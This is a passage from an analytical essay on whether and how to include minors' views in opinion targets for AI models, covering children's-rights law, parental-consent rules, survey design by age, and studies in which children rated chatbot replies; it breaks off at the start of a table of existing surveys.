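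An education ministry that commissions a chatbot for schools and chooses the opinions that will shape it is an administrative authority under Article 3 and part of a state with duties under Article 12. Article 3 may also cover a private supplier, because the Committee interprets "private social welfare institutions" to include companies that provide services critical to children's rights and act on behalf of the government or alongside it. The supplier of a school tutoring system might qualify, but this is much harder to argue for the supplier of a general chatbot that a teenager downloads at home.

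General comments have less authority than the treaty. CRIN's *CRC General Comment on the Best Interests of the Child* describes them as interpretation and analysis of the Convention's articles, with guidance on putting those articles into practice. Participation Pool's *General Comment 12* calls them an "authoritative interpretation" of what states are expected to do under the Convention. Governments ratified the treaty and not the comments, but they would still need a good reason to ignore them. The Committee also holds that people can invoke Article 3 directly in court, though a judge may not accept this, depending on the country's legal system. The joint statement, UNICEF's guidance and the 2026 declaration are recommendations.

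The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, has signed the Convention but is the only UN member state that has not ratified it. Signing requires a country to avoid acting against a treaty's purpose but doesn't require it to carry out every article. A US company that offers its chatbot in a country that has ratified the Convention must still follow that country's laws, including any that put the Convention into effect.

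A careful builder might therefore write that the project "follows the Committee's guidance on hearing children". A private company would be wrong to say that international law requires it to include minors in the training target. The claim would be doubtful even for a ministry, which could meet its duties by hearing children in another way.

### Why due weight is not a survey weight

Article 12 is not an instruction about the numbers w_h in the formula for D(q), as the example below shows. A builder could easily read it as one, because survey researchers and children's-rights lawyers both use the word "weight".

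Suppose a researcher surveys 15-year-olds on whether parents should be able to read a teenager's conversations with a chatbot. Rural teenagers make up 40% of the country's 15-year-olds but only 20% of the sample. To correct this, the researcher gives each rural respondent a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2 and each urban respondent a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Each rural answer counts about 2.7 times as much as an urban one.

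One of the urban respondents has a father who reads her messages to control whom she sees. She understands what the rule would mean and has a lot at stake. One of the rural respondents has never used a chatbot and picked an answer at random. The survey gives her answer a weight of 0.75 and his a weight of 2. These weights are correct for estimating what all 15-year-olds think, but they have nothing to do with maturity. If the researcher had recruited the right number of rural teenagers, both weights would be 1, even though the two respondents would be the same.

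In General comment No. 12, the Committee asks decision-makers to give a child's view due weight by considering how well the child understands the implications of a matter, whether the child can express a view in a reasonable and independent way, and how much the outcome will affect the child. All three can vary with the question. The girl might have a well-considered view about parents reading messages and none about copyright, but her survey weight would be 0.75 for both.

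A builder might try to combine the two ideas by discounting younger respondents, for example by counting each minor's answer as half an adult's. The Committee's reasoning doesn't support this. It states that age alone cannot determine the significance of a child's views, and it wants a case-by-case assessment, which an anonymous questionnaire can't provide. The discount would also turn a rule meant to make adults take children seriously into a reason to undercount them. If 13- to 17-year-olds were 7% of the population aged 13 and over, halving their weights would cut their share of the target substantially, to about 3.6%.

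In a survey, due weight therefore applies after the researcher has estimated what minors think, using ordinary survey weights. When the people who control the model decide how to act on the results, they must consider how well the respondents understood the question and how much the issue affects them.

### When consultation changes nothing

Asking minors for their views and then ignoring them can leave everyone worse off, because the children give up time and some privacy and the company spends money without changing the model. The Committee regards listening alone as insufficient and urges states to avoid "tokenistic approaches", including those that let children speak but fail to give their views due weight. On this view, a developer that doesn't intend to change anything would do better not to run the survey.

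On the usual reading, a decision-maker can give children's views due weight and still decide against them. But the Committee requires an explanation. Children should learn the outcome and how the decision-maker considered their views. In research and consultations, they should also learn how the researchers interpreted what they said and, where necessary, have a chance to challenge the analysis. An AI developer could do much of this cheaply. Before the survey, it would write down which decisions the answers might affect. Afterwards, it would publish what it changed, what it left alone and why, and send respondents a short version they could understand.

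This reply works only if the explanation is honest, and a private company usually decides whether it is. A public record at least lets outsiders compare the children's answers with the company's decisions.

Adding minors' answers to a pooled target automatically gives them some effect on the result, but that effect can be very small. On the earlier question of whether parents should be able to read a teenager's chats, suppose adults are evenly split and every 13- to 17-year-old is opposed. With teenagers at 7% of the population, opposition in the pooled target would be 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.07 = 53.5%. Unanimous opposition from the group with the most at stake would have moved the result by only 3.5 percentage points. The pooled figure accurately estimates what the whole population thinks, but a developer who relied on it alone could hardly claim to have given the teenagers' views due weight.

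## Getting permission from parents and agreement from minors

No general law in the United States or the European Union forbids researchers from asking a 15-year-old what she thinks about AI. But laws do require extra steps first, which depend on the respondent's age, who runs the survey, who pays for it and whether it takes place online. The decision to survey only adults is mostly one of cost and convenience, since a minimum age of 18 lets a survey company skip nearly all of these steps. An 18-year-old can usually consent to research and accept a website's terms without anyone else's agreement.

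### US rules for research with children

Subpart D of the US health department's human-subjects regulations (45 CFR 46) protects children, but only in research that the department (HHS) conducts or supports. It defines a child as anyone below the age at which local law lets them consent to the study's procedures, rather than setting a fixed age. Adulthood begins at 18 in a large majority of states, but not all, according to HHS's FAQ for researchers.

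Many adult surveys are exempt from the regulations, for example because the researchers don't record who gave which answer. Subpart D removes this exemption for surveys and interviews with children, along with the exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments, which might otherwise cover an hour of rating chatbot replies. A team with HHS funding that adds 16-year-olds to an anonymous adult survey therefore has to submit it to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of research. The exemption for reusing existing data still applies to children, so a team that builds a target from someone else's de-identified answers may not need a full review.

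The IRB then decides which of four categories the study belongs to.

| Section | Risk and benefit | Parental permission | Relevance to an opinion target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | One parent can be enough | Ordinary questions about AI, school or public affairs |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | One parent can be enough | Rare, because answering a survey seldom benefits the respondent directly |
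| 46.406 | Slightly more than minimal risk and no direct benefit, but vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Both parents, with exceptions | Only studies of children who share a condition |
| 46.407 | None of the above, but a chance to address a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Both parents, with exceptions | Needs approval from the head of HHS, after expert advice and public comment |

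Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. An opinion survey that exceeds this level has almost no route to approval, since it offers no direct benefit and usually doesn't study a medical condition. The practical answer is to keep the risk minimal. A builder can drop a question about the respondent's own self-harm, or ask instead about chatbots' responses to self-harm in general. HHS accepts that precautions against harm can affect how a study's risk is classified.

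Subpart D requires permission from a parent or guardian and assent from the child. Assent means affirmative agreement, so failing to object doesn't count. When the IRB requires assent, a child who refuses can't take part, even if both parents have agreed. The IRB considers children's age, maturity and psychological state when judging whether they are capable of assent. If adolescents understand about as much as adults, HHS recommends giving them similar information. Researchers usually ask the parent first, but HHS allows the reverse order in some low-risk studies, such as a school study of children's responses to music.

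The IRB can waive parental permission under the conditions that allow it to waive an adult's consent. It can also waive permission for a study designed for children whom parental permission wouldn't reasonably protect, such as neglected or abused children. For this second waiver, the researchers must provide another safeguard, such as an independent advocate for each child, and the waiver must not conflict with other laws. The second waiver doesn't cover a general survey about parents reading messages, because the survey isn't designed for those children. The teenager in the earlier example, whose father reads her messages to control whom she sees, would therefore need his permission to join.

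The IRB can also waive assent, including when children are too young or too impaired to consult. But a child who can't be consulted about taking part probably can't give an opinion to include in the target either.

### When a company collects the answers

Subpart D does not apply when a company pays teenagers to rate its chatbot's replies and receives no HHS funding for the work. Universities commonly review all their research on people to a similar standard, regardless of who funds it, so the same questionnaire could go through a full ethics review at a university and none at an AI company. The company must still follow privacy law, which protects personal data but does not settle many of the ethical questions.

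In the United States, the main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). Its current regulation, published in the eCFR as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, defines a child as someone under 13. The rule applies to commercial websites and online services that target children, or whose operators know they are collecting a child's personal information. It excludes most nonprofit organisations. Operators must notify a parent and obtain the parent's verifiable consent before collecting this information. Parents can consent by signed form, card transaction, video call or a check of official identification, among other methods.

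Under COPPA, personal information includes names, email addresses and persistent identifiers such as IP addresses and cookie numbers. A survey answer also counts if the operator collects it online from the child and combines it with any of these. An online questionnaire that doesn't ask for names can still fall under the rule.

The Federal Trade Commission's amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires operators to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission states that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. Some commenters objected that separate consent would hinder independent research, but the commission adopted the requirement. The amendments took effect in June 2025, and most of their requirements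 have been binding since 22 April 2026.

If a survey company interviews 11-year-olds online and wants to send their identifiable answers to an AI developer for training, it must let parents accept the survey but refuse the transfer, and it can't exclude a child because a parent refuses the transfer. The company should not need this separate consent if it sends only the percentage of each age group that chose each answer, because those percentages don't identify any child. They are usually all the developer needs for an opinion target.

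COPPA has no equivalent for ages 13 to 17. A commercial survey of 15-year-olds does not need a parent's consent under COPPA, though state law may add duties.

Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal basis for using the child's data. If the child is under 16, a parent must give or authorise that consent, though member states can lower the age to as little as 13. Article 8 is often mistaken for a general age of consent to data collection, but it doesn't cover paper questionnaires, classroom interviews, or organisations that rely on another legal basis, as many universities do when they treat research as a task in the public interest. Complying with Article 8 doesn't make a study ethical or mean that a minor has assented. Article 9 separately restricts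 the use of data about people's politics, religion, health or sexuality, whatever their age.

The market-research industry has its own codes. The international code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research trade body, requires a parent's or guardian's consent for collecting children's data. The UK's Market Research Society requires a responsible adult's permission for participants under 16. These codes bind the organisations' members, so they may not cover an AI company that runs its own survey.

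In their joint statement on AI, the ITU and its co-signatories go further than most of these rules by calling for informed consent from parents or caregivers before AI systems collect or process the personal data of anyone under 18. But the recommendation mentions only adults' consent, so a company could follow it fully without asking a 16-year-old whether she wants to take part.

### Platform terms and paid work

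These laws don't affect most preference datasets because the recruitment platforms already exclude minors. Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk both require people to be at least 18. This limit comes from the platforms' contract terms rather than public law, but researchers who use the platforms have to accept it. One reason for the limit is that courts in many countries let minors back out of most contracts, which makes payment terms and assignments of rights unreliable.

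Child-labour law is a weaker explanation for excluding minors from rating work. US federal rules generally allow non-farm employment from age 14, with limits on hours below 16 and a ban on hazardous jobs below 18. These rules cover employees, but crowdwork platforms usually treat raters as independent contractors. The International Labour Organization's minimum-age convention sets a general minimum of 15, permits light work from 13, and reserves work likely to harm a young person's health, safety or morals for adults. Rating homework explanations for an hour would plausibly count as light work, but sorting violent or sexual material would not, and developers should keep minors away from it whatever their contractual status.

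A small reward for completing one questionnaire, such as the equivalent of $10 that Pew gave most qualifying households for its teen survey, is different from a wage. A 15-year-old who rates replies for several hours a week and earns more the faster she works is doing a job, even if the company calls it participation. AI developers who want minors' judgments would do better to recruit them for short studies than to let them join a commercial rating pool.

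### The procedure, step by step

The following order suits a university study and a company's own project. For a company the second step may be voluntary.

1. Classify the risk. Go through the survey question by question, since one item about abuse can change the classification of an otherwise harmless questionnaire. Consider the harm from a leak as well as the distress of answering.
2. Seek review. A company without an ethics board can hire an independent one, and should do so before it recruits anyone.
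3. Inform the parent. Explain the topics, the length, the payment and who will see the answers. If the parent won't see them, make that clear now. Offer sample questions, but not the child's completed questionnaire.
4. Obtain permission. Keep a record of it. For children under 13, use a method that COPPA accepts, and ask about disclosure to other companies as a separate question.
5. Obtain assent. Explain the study to the minor directly, in words that suit the age, and require an active "yes". Make it as easy to decline as to agree, and let respondents skip questions.
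6. Protect the answers from the parent. Let the minor answer alone, don't email a copy to the household account, and don't publish results for groups so small that a parent could recognise a child. If the team would have to report a threat to the minor's safety, it should warn the minor before the questions begin.
7. Allow withdrawal. Let the minor stop at any time without losing the reward. Give a date until which the team can still delete the answers.
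8. State whether the answers will train a model. Put this statement in the information for both the parent and the minor, before either agrees. Distinguish between testing a model against group totals, training it on individual ratings, and publishing the data for others to use.

The sixth step can conflict with the law. Under COPPA, parents can review the personal information an operator has collected from a child under 13. A company that stores a child's answers next to an email address may therefore have to show those answers to the parent. The safest solution is to collect no identifiers with the answers, or to delete the link quickly, so that nobody can retrieve a particular child's responses. A company that keeps identifiable answers from children under 13 should not promise to keep them secret from parents.

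Once a team has trained a model on survey answers, it can't easily remove one respondent's influence, even though it can subtract their answers from the survey percentages in seconds. To be honest with respondents and parents, the company would need to state on its permission and assent forms that after the training date it can delete the record but not undo its effect. Respondents may also reach adulthood during a long project. HHS doesn't treat earlier permission and assent as equivalent to an adult's consent, so if researchers under its rules still contact such a respondent, or still analyse data that identify them, they must normally obtain that person's own consent or a waiver.

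Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, followed much of this sequence when building a dataset of young people's conversations with chatbots. After ethics approval, they explained the study to parents and obtained oral consent over Zoom and then written confirmation. They then contacted the teenagers, obtained their assent, and reminded them at the start of each session that they could withdraw. Participants chose which parts of their chat histories to share and received a $15 gift card.

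This care took time, and the study had only 15 participants, 11 of them aged 13 to 17. The participants supplied 344 conversations, which the team split into 3,999 short exchanges. Three adult researchers then decided which exchanges were risky. Using adults was defensible because the conversations included disclosures about mental health, but it left the dataset without ratings from the minors themselves.

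### What Pew lost on the way to 1,458 teenagers

A national Pew survey shows what getting permission involves at scale. McClain and colleagues recruited teenagers through parents who already belonged to an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos. An independent IRB examined the plan at a full board meeting because of the risks of surveying minors. Subpart D probably didn't require this review, since Pew's main funder is a private charity.

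| Stage | Remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members invited | 3,516 | |
| Completed the screening questions | 2,331 | 1,185 |
| Confirmed as parents of a 13- to 17-year-old | 2,067 | 264 |
| Gave permission to contact the teenager | 1,618 | 449 |
| Teenager started | 1,506 | 112 |
| Teenager finished | 1,461 | 45 |
| Kept after quality checks | 1,458 | 3 |

Among eligible households, Pew lost far more interviews because of parents' decisions than because of teenagers' decisions. About 22% of eligible parents (449) did not give permission. Once a parent had agreed, 90% of the teenagers completed the survey. Pew counts all 449 parents as having broken off the survey, so some may have abandoned the questionnaire without making a decision.

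The study-level response rate was 45%, which is 1,458 divided by the 3,252 invited panel members who were not ruled out as ineligible. The cumulative rate was only 1.2% (0.08 × 0.33 × 0.45), because about 8% of the people Ipsos approached had joined the panel and 33% of those were still active when the survey began.

Parental permission explains little of the 1.2% cumulative rate, so that figure is a weak argument against surveying minors. If all 449 parents had agreed and their teenagers had completed the survey at the same 90% rate, the study-level rate would have been about 57% and the cumulative rate about 1.5%. Most of the loss happened when Ipsos recruited and kept its adult panel, and it would also have lowered the cumulative rate for a survey of adults from that panel.

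Pew's results represent teenagers who live with their parents, so they don't cover those in institutions or living on their own. The sampling frame left these teenagers out, so the response rate doesn't reflect their absence. Subpart D would not have required excluding them. Its special conditions for children in state care apply only to the two categories of research that need both parents' permission, and a guardian with the legal authority to consent to a child's general medical care can give permission for a low-risk survey. Reaching these teenagers would require a different list of people to contact.

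### Who disappears when parents must agree

Researchers distinguish active consent, where a child takes part only if a parent agrees, from passive consent, where a child takes part unless a parent objects. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from school studies, where those that require a signed form usually enrol a smaller share of pupils than those that accept a parent's silence. Many of the pupils who aren't enrolled have parents who never returned the form, so reminders and help from teachers can bring some of them into the study.

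The pupils who remain are not a random sample. Pupils who use drugs, for instance, may be less likely to return a signed form, so a study that requires active consent can underestimate drug use. Research on consent mostly concerns risky behaviour of this kind and doesn't measure how much consent requirements distort estimates of opinions about AI. But the same selection could bias those estimates as well as shrink the sample.

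If a share r of minors drops out because their parents don't agree, and their answers to a question differ from those of the remaining minors by d percentage points, the estimate is off by r × d points. With Pew's 22%, a 10-point difference would produce an error of about 2.2 points, less than the survey's 3.3-point margin of error. In a school where half the forms never came back, the same difference would produce an error of 5 points.

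If refusals leave a survey with too few girls or boys, weighting can correct the imbalance because the population figures are known. Pew weights its teenagers by characteristics including age, gender, race, income and region. It has no population figure for how strict parents are, so it can't correct for differences in strictness between parents who give permission and those who refuse. The resulting error is likely to be largest on questions about parental control, privacy and secret chatbot use, because the children of parents who refuse may have unusual experiences in these areas. Developers should report the number of refusals and treat the results on those questions with more caution.

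Passive consent would reduce this problem, but legal rules limit when researchers can use it. Subpart D defines permission as a parent's agreement, so researchers under its rules would generally need a waiver to treat silence as permission. COPPA requires a parent to authorise the data collection. Passive consent is most defensible for an anonymous, low-risk school survey of older teenagers, where parents have a real chance to object and each pupil has a real chance to decline.

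### Protection and exclusion

The case for leaving minors out is strongest when they bear a risk and others benefit. A 13-year-old may understand a question about chatbots but not that her answer could influence a commercial product for years. She may also find it hard to refuse a teacher, a parent or a company whose product she likes. A small team protects children by not surveying them if it can't keep their answers confidential or respond properly when a child discloses abuse.

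But excluding everyone under 18 also has drawbacks, as it did in medical research. Researchers long tested most drugs on adults, so doctors had to guess at doses for children. In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health began to require the researchers it funds to include children unless they could justify excluding them on scientific or ethical grounds.

The comparison has limits, because a missing opinion is much less likely than a wrong dose to kill a child. The earlier calculation also showed that leaving out teenagers may barely change a pooled target. Leaving them out matters more when a developer needs to know what teenagers themselves think, for instance about a chatbot alerting their parents, because no amount of adult data can show whether the developer has guessed correctly.

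The arguments for protecting minors justify keeping them out of disturbing rating tasks, open-ended paid work and studies that can't protect their answers, but not out of short, anonymous surveys about ordinary subjects. Subpart D already allows such surveys with one parent's permission. A developer with the money to train a large model can usually afford to get that permission, so a platform's adults-only rule explains why the developer's dataset excludes minors but is a poor reason to keep excluding them.

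## Surveying minors at different ages

Once a builder has permission and assent, a minor still has to understand the words of each question, remember anything relevant, form a judgement and match it to one of the options. These abilities develop over many years, so a question that works at 16 can produce nearly random answers at 8.

*Improving Data Quality when Surveying Children and Adolescents* (de Leeuw, 2011) advises against questionnaires for children under 7. *Children as Respondents in Survey Research* (Borgers, de Leeuw and Hox, 2000) allowed short, game-like questions from age 4, but warned that children this young will nod or say yes to please an adult. For an opinion target, 7 is the more sensible minimum, because a child's answers in a game are hard to compare with an adult's choice among five options.

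| Age | Type of questionnaire | Answer options | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | No standard questionnaire; short play-based questions at most | Pictures or a simple yes or no | Pleasing the adult, very short attention span |
| 7–10 | Short questions about the present; fully structured interviews from about 9 | 2–3, all labelled, preferably with pictures | Literal interpretation, negations, vague words, suggestion |
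| 11–15 | Similar to an adult questionnaire, with simpler wording and more time | 4–5, all labelled | Influence of parents and classmates, boredom, joke answers |
| 16–17 | Adult questionnaire, tested on this age group first | 5–7 | Group norms, especially on sensitive topics |

The age boundaries are approximate. De Leeuw's minimum age of 7 comes mainly from research in Western Europe and the United States, and children with less schooling may develop these abilities later.

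### Wording and answer options

A long question is not necessarily a hard one. De Leeuw prefers several short sentences to one long sentence with subordinate clauses, and recommends checking the text with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

Reading age = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 10.59

Only about half of readers at the age given by the readability formula would understand the text, so a question should score about two years below the respondents' age. The formula is crude, but de Leeuw reports that it does better than teachers and linguists, who usually underestimate a text's difficulty by several years.

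It can't detect a question that children interpret too literally. Borgers and colleagues describe children who said they had not been on a school field trip because they had been on a class field trip. In the pilot of a British survey of 11- to 16-year-olds, some respondents tried to guess the interviewer's age when the interviewer read out the phrase "people my age".

Negations such as "AI should not give advice" are difficult for children until about age 12. An experiment in *Response Effects in Surveys on Children and Adolescents* (Borgers, Sikkel and Hox, 2004) found no effect of negation on reliability, but the children gave consistently different answers to negative and positive versions of a question. For an opinion target this is worse than unreliability, because an error that always runs in the same direction doesn't average out in a larger sample.

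The same experiment suggested that about four answer options work best, which is more than de Leeuw recommends for 7- to 10-year-olds. Children may be able to handle more options if these are pictures. One British study successfully used a row of seven faces, from happy to sad, with children as young as 10. A cautious builder could use three options for 9-year-olds and four or five from age 11.

De Leeuw would offer "don't know" only when there is reason to think that children lack a view, because younger ones use it to avoid answering. That is often the case with AI. McClain and colleagues found that 17% of US teenagers were unsure how AI would affect them personally, and 25% were unsure whether it would do better or worse than people at one of the jobs in the survey. Teenagers should have the option, because without it those who are unsure would have to skip the question or pick an opinion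 they don't hold. An interviewer can first ask younger children whether they have ever used a chatbot and skip the opinion questions if they haven't.

Children aged 7 to 10 also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. If a share *a* of them always says yes, and a share *p* of the rest really agrees, the survey will record agreement of a + (1 − a)p. For example, if 20% always say yes and the rest are evenly split, recorded agreement is 60%. Asking "What do you think of chatbots?" with a choice of faces is less prone to this bias than asking "Chatbots are good. Do you agree?"

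### How reliable the answers are

Borgers and colleagues combined data from three classroom studies on 29 scales, including attitude scales. They used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently respondents answer several questions about the same thing and normally runs from 0 to 1. The average alpha was 0.65 at ages 9 to 10, 0.70 at 11 to 12, and 0.83 at 14 to 15. The youngest group falls slightly below 0.70, which researchers often treat as the minimum for a usable scale, but Borgers and colleagues consider its answers reasonably reliable. Girls' answers were barely more consistent than boys' (0.78 and 0.77).

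These figures are better evidence of a trend with age than of the error in any one percentage. Alpha describes a set of questions, while an opinion target usually uses each question separately. Alpha can also overstate how reliable young children's answers are, because a child who says yes to everything looks perfectly consistent if all the statements are worded in the same direction.

Reading questions aloud removes only part of the difficulty. In a Dutch study, an instructor read 25 yes-or-no questions to 443 children aged 7 and 8. The reliability of the answers (alpha) was still lower among children with weaker reading comprehension (0.77) than among the others (0.83). Borgers and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is understanding language, whether written or spoken.

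*Item nonresponse in questionnaire research with children* (Hox and Borgers, 2001) found that skipped questions were relatively rare across five sets of school questionnaires. Children tend to skip fewer questions when they answer on a computer. A Dutch study of primary-school pupils found 5.7% of answers missing on a computer and 14.1% on paper, where a bored or careless child can miss an entire page.

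A child can complete a questionnaire without understanding it. Fuchs, a survey researcher, notes that younger children skip fewer questions with ambiguous answer scales than older children do. He attributes this to their stage of development, not to better answers. A 9-year-old may not notice that "sometimes" could mean anything from daily to twice a year.

The effect of guessing on a target is easy to calculate. If a share *g* of respondents picks at random among N options, then

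recorded share = (1 − g) × true share + g/N

Suppose 80% of both 9-year-olds and 15-year-olds would choose the first of two options if they understood the question, but 30% of the 9-year-olds guess at random. The survey will record 80% for the older group and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% for the younger one. A developer might conclude that opinion changes with age when only comprehension does. The margin of error doesn't account for guessing, because it only covers chance in who took part.

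### Parents and classmates nearby

From about age 10, children become less suggestible but more concerned with what their peers think. Even the distance between computers in the room affected how openly US high-school students answered questions about illegal drugs. Dutch children in the last years of primary school gave fewer socially desirable answers on a computer, where they had more privacy.

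At home, the person who overhears a child's answers is more likely to be a parent. British researchers let 11- to 15-year-olds hear recorded questions through headphones and mark their answers in a booklet, which helped weak readers and gave the children some privacy from their families. A phone with earphones could do the same today. Privacy matters most for questions about secret chatbot use or parents' access to messages. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbots, also warns that children may withhold sensitive information when nobody can assure them of confidentiality.

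Teenagers need enough time as well as privacy. According to de Leeuw, a 12-year-old takes about one and a half times as long as an adult to process information, so a survey that takes an adult 10 minutes may take a 12-year-old 15. Discarding slow respondents or setting a time limit based on adults would exclude some of the more careful teenagers.

Before the main survey, researchers should have a few minors of each age answer the questions while explaining what they think each one means. Children of 7 to 10 often think aloud naturally, although they need practice and frequent prompts. Older adolescents may find thinking aloud embarrassing, so an interviewer can ask them to put the question in their own words. De Leeuw cites a US study that tested questions this way on 9-year-olds and on 13- and 14-year-olds, then revised them. The revised questions produced fewer errors when the researchers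 compared the pupils' answers with those of parents and teachers.

### One opinion question for three ages

The adult version below paraphrases Pew's question about AI and society. The other two versions are possible rewrites that would still need testing with children.

| | Adult | Age 14 | Age 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do you think the impact of artificial intelligence on society over the next 20 years will be positive or negative? | Think about the next 20 years. Will AI do people more good or more harm? | Some computers can talk with you. We call them AI. Think about when you are grown up. What will AI do? |
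| Options | Very positive; somewhat positive; equally positive and negative; somewhat negative; very negative; not sure | A lot more good; a little more good; the same amount of each; a little more harm; a lot more harm; not sure | Good things; bad things; some of each (each with a face) |
| Reading age of the question | 18.5 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

The adult version's high score comes largely from long words such as "artificial intelligence", which many 14-year-olds know. Only 8% of Pew's teenagers chose "not sure" on the society question, so the rewrite for 14-year-olds may be unnecessary. A 9-year-old does need a different question, but this one also changes the subject from AI in general to computers that talk, and looks about ten years ahead instead of twenty. Even ten years may be too far, since de Leeuw recommends questions about the here and now for this age. A question about whether AI does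 good things today would be easier to answer, but the answer wouldn't be a forecast.

The three versions may therefore lack measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if people with the same opinion are equally likely to give each answer, whatever their age group and whichever version they see:

P(answer | opinion, age group, version) = P(answer | opinion)

Merging an adult survey's answer options to match a shorter children's list can't recover what a child would have chosen from the longer list. Suppose an adult and a 9-year-old both think that AI will do slightly more good than harm. The adult chooses "somewhat positive", while the child, who has only three options, reasonably picks "some of each". If a researcher then merges the adult's two positive options, the adult counts as positive and the child as mixed, although they agree. Merging can be harmless in itself. For example, Pew's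 adults and teenagers are about 0.19 apart on this question whether or not the two positive options and the two negative options are combined.

Identical wording doesn't guarantee invariance either. Fuchs reports that question order affected the youngest respondents least, because they were more likely to ignore earlier questions when interpreting a new one. Questions about job losses could therefore make 15-year-olds answer the next question about AI more pessimistically without changing 9-year-olds' answers.

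When several questions measure one attitude, researchers can test for this statistically. They model each answer as

x = τ + λθ + e

where θ is the person's attitude, λ is how strongly the question reflects it, τ is the typical answer when θ is zero, and e is random error. If λ is the same at every age, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things. To compare average attitudes between ages, they also need τ to be the same.

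That test can't be used on a single question, but an experiment can give part of the answer. A builder could randomly assign half of the 14-year-olds and half of the adults to the simpler wording, and the rest to the adult wording. With 500 people in each half, the experiment would detect wording effects of about 6 percentage points or more on an evenly split question. If the wording makes no difference within either age group, the simpler version can replace the adult one for everyone. Interviews are still needed to check that teenagers and adults understand the words the same way.

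Adults can answer a question written for 12-year-olds, and giving both groups the same wording avoids one source of false differences, which is a good reason not to tailor questions too finely by age. If 9-year-olds get a separate children's version, their results are better reported separately, without calculating how far their answers are from adults', unless an experiment with 11- and 12-year-olds shows that the two versions produce comparable answers.

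### Asking minors to compare chatbot replies

Pairwise ratings, where someone chooses the better of two replies, look easier than survey questions because there are only two options. But the replies themselves may be long, and the rater has to remember the first while judging the second. The task could look like this:

| | Adult | Age 14 | Age 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Two full replies, possibly several hundred words each | Two replies of up to about 150 words, on a subject that teenagers ask about | Two recorded replies of two or three sentences |
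| Question | Which reply is more helpful, accurate and safe? | Which answer would help you more with this homework? | Which answer do you like best? |
| Options | A five- or seven-point scale from A to B | A, much more; A, a little more; B, a little more; B, much more; neither would help | The first; the second; I like them the same |

Ratings of AI replies are even less comparable across ages than survey answers, because a 9-year-old may prefer a reply with a joke in it while an adult prefers a more accurate one. Young raters give good evidence on clarity and tone. They can't judge whether an explanation is accurate if they haven't learned the subject yet, and often adults can't either.

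Shortening the replies makes the task manageable but can remove what children care about. In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (2025), children developed their own criteria for generative AI and rated it on them. One complained that a six-paragraph answer was hard to understand, and another found long paragraphs "very intimidating". They also wanted step-by-step explanations. One boy asked for a refresher on long division instead of the answer to 457 ÷ 9, because he said being given the answer would be cheating. If researchers cut both replies to three sentences, they will not learn which model writes too much for a child. It is better to instruct each model to answer a 9-year-old and compare the replies as written, rejecting any pair that is too long for a child to hold in mind.

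Researchers also need to randomise which reply comes first. If 70% of attentive raters prefer reply A, but 30% of all raters pick whatever they see first, A will get 79% of the choices when it always comes first and 49% when it always comes second. Randomising the order gives 64%, which shows A ahead but understates its lead. Repeating a few pairs in reverse order helps identify raters who always choose by position.

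### Studies in which minors have judged AI output

In some recent studies, minors judged model outputs. These studies are much smaller or narrower than the preference datasets made with adults, and none provides a ready-made opinion target.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) come closest to a pairwise rating in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15 through an online research platform. Everyone read two conversations, written with GPT-4.5 and shown in random order. In both, a chatbot responds to a student whose classmates have ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot says things such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen". The "transparent" one points out that AI has no feelings and gives more impersonal advice.

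Among those who stated a preference (including for both styles), 66.8% of the adolescents chose the relational style for themselves and 53.4% of the parents chose it for their child. The analysis left out 27 adolescents who didn't want to chat with either bot and 4 who weren't sure. Including them lowers the adolescents' figure to about 60%, so the treatment of "neither" and "don't know" answers can change the results considerably. The adolescents also rated the relational chatbot higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64 out of 5) and emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83). Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful, although the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88.

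The random order and the matched length (175 and 179 words) are strengths. But the study used only one scenario, and the participants read conversations instead of having them. The student's lines also differ between the versions, so the chatbot's style may not explain the whole difference. The participants were not typical either, since 90% of the adolescents had used ChatGPT. The adolescents who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety and poorer family and peer relationships than the rest. It is therefore doubtful that a developer should simply give adolescents the style most of them prefer.

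*EDUMATH* (2025) had pupils at two schools solve and compare maths problems written by humans and by a language model. They solved both kinds about equally often but preferred the model's. At the school where the model adapted problems to each pupil's interests, all but one pupil preferred the model's version, and a large majority said they liked the topic. The human-written problems were not personalised in the same way, so this result is stronger evidence for personalising problems than for using AI to write them.

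*Flawed but Memorable* (2026) reports a study by Lee and Song in which sixth-graders and their teachers compared explanations of programming concepts by AI and by human instructors. Both groups valued clarity and relatability, but they preferred different explanations. Pupils had more trouble than teachers telling which explanations came from AI. So a teacher's choice can be a poor guide to a pupil's, even when both apply the same criteria.

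Most work on child safety relies on adults or language models to judge replies, so it doesn't show which replies minors prefer. In *CAREBench* (2026), parents decided whether replies were acceptable. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) based its overall preference ratings on three adults, one of whom had no children. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a language model judged whether replies were safe for teenagers. Three such models agreed 85.3% of the time in one check, but that doesn't show that teenagers would agree with them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier review that found that adults often define what counts as safe.

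### Existing surveys with usable answers

Several large surveys already contain answers from minors, and researchers can obtain respondent-level data from most of them.

| Survey | Ages | Countries | Opinions covered |
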